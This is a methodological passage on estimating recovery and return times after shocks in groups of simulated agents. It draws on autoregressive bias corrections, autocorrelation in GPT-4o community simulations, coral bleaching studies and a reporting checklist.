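The persistence, φ, is the share of a deviation that carries over from one step to the next. In Dongre's regression, φ is 1 + b. The return time, defined as the time a deviation takes to fall to 37% of its initial size, is −1/ln φ, or about 9.5 steps when φ is 0.9.

Estimates of the persistence φ from short records are too low on average. Kendall's approximation for the average error is −(1 + 3φ)/n, where n is the number of observations. For a true φ of 0.9, the approximation gives the following results.

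| Observations | Average estimate of φ | Return time it implies |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.53 | 1.6 steps |
| 20 | 0.72 | 3.0 |
| 50 | 0.83 | 5.2 |
| 100 | 0.86 | 6.8 |
| Unlimited | 0.90 | 9.5 |

With ten observations, a recovery that takes 9.5 steps therefore appears to take 1.6. Sørbye, Nicolau and Rue (2020) point out in *Model-based bias correction for short AR(1) and AR(2) processes* that the formula is rough for so few observations, but they agree that the usual estimates are severely biased with fewer than about 50 observations.

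The bias arises mainly because the average level has to come from the same short record. If cooperation happens to stay high for all ten rounds, the calculated average is also high, and the values seem to stay close to it. *Bias Correction of Persistence Measures in Fractionally Integrated Models* (2013) finds that the bias is worse for processes with long memory, which recover most slowly.

More runs don't remove the bias if the average is still estimated separately for each run. A hundred runs of ten rounds would again give a mean estimate close to 0.53, only with a smaller standard error. Taking the level from the control runs reduces the bias. When the level is known, the usual approximation for the bias is −2φ/n, and the average estimate with ten observations rises from 0.53 to 0.72. A deliberate shock also helps, because a displacement of 50 points is easier to distinguish from noise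 than ordinary fluctuations are.

Sørbye and colleagues corrected estimates from short records by simulating very large numbers of such records and working backwards from the estimates to the true values. For records of 15 observations, the correction removed nearly all of the average bias but raised the typical error from 0.263 to 0.286. It also turned estimates above 0.5 into values close to 1. With so few observations, an apparently quick recovery and no recovery at all can produce the same estimate.

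In a short record, slow recovery is almost indistinguishable from no recovery, which is an example of the unit-root problem. If φ is the fraction of a deviation that carries over to the next step, a process with φ = 1 is a random walk and never recovers, whereas one with φ = 0.98 recovers with a return time of about 50 steps. The standard check is the Dickey–Fuller test, which assumes a random walk unless the data contradict it. With 25 observations, the estimate of φ has to be below about 0.5 to reject that assumption at the usual 5% level. If the true value is 0.9, the average estimate is about 0.75, so the test will usually miss the recovery.

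A failure to reject the random walk is therefore not evidence of permanent damage. A clearly negative slope doesn't prove recovery either when the record is very short. A rough extrapolation of the test to seven pairs suggests that a slope near −1 is not low enough to rule out a random walk, so Dongre's regressions are weak evidence against one. It would help to run longer conversations, and to start some far above the level they supposedly return to and others far below it.

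### Measuring recovery without a shock

When shocking a group is impossible or unsafe, researchers can estimate its return time indirectly from its ordinary fluctuations. They can use the lag-1 autocorrelation, which is the correlation between each value and the next. If the group recovers exponentially and the disturbances are independent, this correlation equals φ, the fraction of a deviation that remains after one step.

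*Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied this to simulated communities of GPT-4o agents. Each day, every agent chose a factory to work in, shared its output with the other workers and paid a fixed living cost. Agents that couldn't pay were removed, and agents could bring in new residents, so population size served as a measure of the community's health. In some communities, about half the agents were prompted to reject a particular value, such as benevolence or tradition.

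| Condition | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Implied return time | Distance to the collapse threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| No value prompt | 0.985 | 66 days | 19.0 agents |
| Half reject benevolence | 0.993 | 142 days | 5.4 |
| Half reject power | 0.989 | 90 days | 11.2 |
| Half reject tradition | 0.958 | 23 days | 21.4 |

The last column shows how far the stable population lies above the size at which collapse begins, based on a separate estimate of how the population changes at each size. Both measures put the four conditions in the same order, as the theory of slowing near a tipping point predicts. Both come from the same simulations, so they are not independent confirmations.

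The return times are much less certain than their order. Zhang and colleagues pooled pairs of successive days from communities that had started with between 3 and 33 agents. If they measured all deviations from one common average, lasting differences between communities would raise the autocorrelation. For example, if 90% of the variation in population size were between communities and the persistence within each community were only 0.85, the pooled autocorrelation would be 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.85 = 0.985. This is the value in the first row, but each community would recover in about 6 days, not the 66 that the pooled figure implies.

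The calculation also excluded communities that collapsed, so its figures describe only those that survived. Slow disturbances or a longer memory can also raise autocorrelation, so a change in it is more a reason to run a shock experiment, where possible, than a substitute for one.

### Shocking the group a second time

A second, identical shock can reveal effects of the first that remain in the agents' notes and logs after cooperation returns to normal. The experimenter applies it in the same round to copies of the previously shocked group and copies of an unshocked control group. If cooperation falls by 50 points in the control group but only 20 in the previously shocked group, the first shock changed something that the cooperation curve did not show. The experimenter also needs to run copies of both groups without the second shock, to subtract any difference that was already present.

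Coral reefs provide a natural version of this test. Corals bleach when heat makes them lose the algae that live in their tissue, and many then die. The Great Barrier Reef bleached severely in 2016 and again in 2017. *Ecological memory modifies the cumulative impact of recurrent climate extremes* (Hughes, Kerry and colleagues, 2019) found that the damage from the second heatwave depended on the first. *Emergent properties in the responses of tropical corals to recurrent climate extremes* (Hughes, Kerry and colleagues), a later study of five bleaching events between 1998 and 2020, found that severe bleaching took more heat in regions that had bleached one to three years earlier. Regions that had not bleached for a decade or longer were the most vulnerable.

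A reef can respond more mildly to a second heatwave without its individual corals having toughened. *Marine heatwaves modulate the genotypic and physiological responses of reef‐building corals* (Brown, Genin and colleagues, 2023) compared two reefs during the 2020 heatwave. In the heatwaves of 2016 and 2017, Lizard Island had lost many corals, while Heron Island had hardly bleached.

| Survival in 2020 | Lizard Island | Heron Island |
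|---|---|---|
| *Pocillopora*, large colonies | 81% | 21% |
| *Pocillopora*, small colonies | 79% | 15% |
| *Stylophora*, large colonies | 100% | 50% |
| *Stylophora*, small colonies | 100% | 58% |

The small colonies were probably too young to have lived through the earlier heatwaves, yet at Lizard Island they survived about as well as the large ones. This suggests that the population had changed rather than the individual corals, and genetic tests support that explanation. The two reefs shared only one combination of coral and algae, which suggests that the heatwaves had replaced the vulnerable types. But that combination also did better at Lizard Island, where all 48 tested pieces survived, compared with 6 of 12 at Heron Island. Other differences between the reefs could have contributed, and the experiment lasted 232 days at Heron Island but 107 at Lizard Island.

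The same ambiguity appears in worldwide coral data. *Severe and widespread coral reef damage* found that sensitivity to heat was generally highest in 2015–16 and lowest in 2016–17, and suggests that either corals adjusted or the most vulnerable ones died. The second explanation applies to agents when an operator replaces those that did worst in the first shock or an experimenter drops the groups that collapsed. Keeping every group in the comparison avoids this problem.

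An earlier shock can also make the next one worse. *Short-term improvement of heat tolerance in naturally growing Acropora corals in Okinawa* reports that corals in Hawaii suffered heat stress in 2014 and 2015, and that cumulative mortality was highest in 2015 even though some areas bleached less. This may be because the corals had not finished recovering. Recovery can be hard to judge by appearance. *Coral histology reveals consistent declines in tissue integrity during a marine heatwave* found damaged tissue even in corals that had not visibly bleached.

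If a system responds differently when the same shock is repeated, its full state had not returned, but that does not prove the system keeps records. *Training Ecosystems* (Samanta, Hazan and Levin, 2026) simulated two competing species and repeatedly added the same number of animals to one of them. The model had no memory store, and its full state was the two population sizes. Across about 220,000 settings, the time to return to within 5% of the level before each pulse grew longer with repetition in 30.0%, grew shorter in 3.2% and stayed about the same in 66.8%. Where the return time changed, the populations could not have returned exactly to their starting sizes. In more than half of the settings, the starting equilibrium is unstable, so a pulse could push the populations away from it permanently. The study measured each return against the level just before that pulse, which can hide a lasting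 shift because the reference level moves too.

For the twenty agents, the experimenter should therefore keep the control group as the reference for both shocks. To detect a hidden change, the experimenter should repeat the first shock exactly. A test of learning needs a second shock that differs in its details.

### The effort of staying recovered

Two groups can behave the same way while one needs much more help to keep it up. Ziegler (2026) examined this in *When Regulation Has Memory*, using a simulated controller rather than a language model. The controller corrected itself to hold its uncertainty at a target, and a variable called the gain measured how strong the corrections were. Under the same random disturbances, correcting after each one arrived required a higher average gain than correcting before it in all nine combinations of settings. In the main setting, a measure of the controller's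 internal state was broadly similar whether it corrected before or after.

The differences were small, at most 0.007 for a gain that started between 0.04 and 0.12. Ziegler also raised the target and lowered it again, and found that the gain followed different paths up and down. The paper calls this hysteresis, but the target moved at only one speed and the gain adjusted slowly, so the gap between the paths could be lag. Either way, a measure of recovery should include the effort needed to maintain it. A group that holds 90% cooperation with thirty warning messages per round has not recovered in the same way as one that needs five. Messages, retries, checks and human interventions are easy to count, and evaluators should count them in the control runs too.

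### Return of state and return of function

So far d(t) has measured distance from the control group regardless of direction. That is suitable for deciding whether the shock left a trace, but not whether the trace is harmful. Proverbio and colleagues describe resilience as the ability to preserve and recover functions, such as a cell's ability to keep a steady internal environment. A system can recover its function without returning to its old state, or appear to have returned to that state but still work less well.

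The corals at Lizard Island are an example of the first case. The reef did not regain its earlier mix of corals, but it coped better with the next heatwave, and its *Pocillopora* built their skeletons three times as fast as those at Heron Island. Brown and colleagues warn that such gains come with trade-offs. The survivors seemed to depend more on catching food and less on their algae, which may be a disadvantage under other conditions.

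Whether a lasting change is an improvement can depend on how often shocks occur. The group that keeps checking payments settles at 87% cooperation and falls only to 70% in later disruptions, while a group that forgets returns to 90% but falls to 40% each time. The checking group's cooperation is therefore 3 points lower in each normal round and 30 points higher in each of the ten rounds of a disruption. Leaving aside the recovery periods, it cooperates more overall if fewer than about 100 normal rounds pass between disruptions.

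The experimenter should therefore choose a measure of function, such as total coins earned, separately from the measure of state and before seeing the results. Otherwise it is too easy to describe any change afterwards as damage or as learning.

### What to report

A report on recovery should state:

- what counts as part of the group, what the shock was, when it ended, and which records of it remained
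- how many shocked and control runs there were, and from which saved state they started
- the tolerance, and how long a group had to stay within it to count as recovered
- the residual r and the speed of recovery for each curve shape fitted, with error bars based on whole runs
- the observation time, and how many runs had not returned when it ended
- whether single runs behaved like the average
- the response to a second shock, and the effort needed to keep the group at its level
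- the change in function, separately from the change in state
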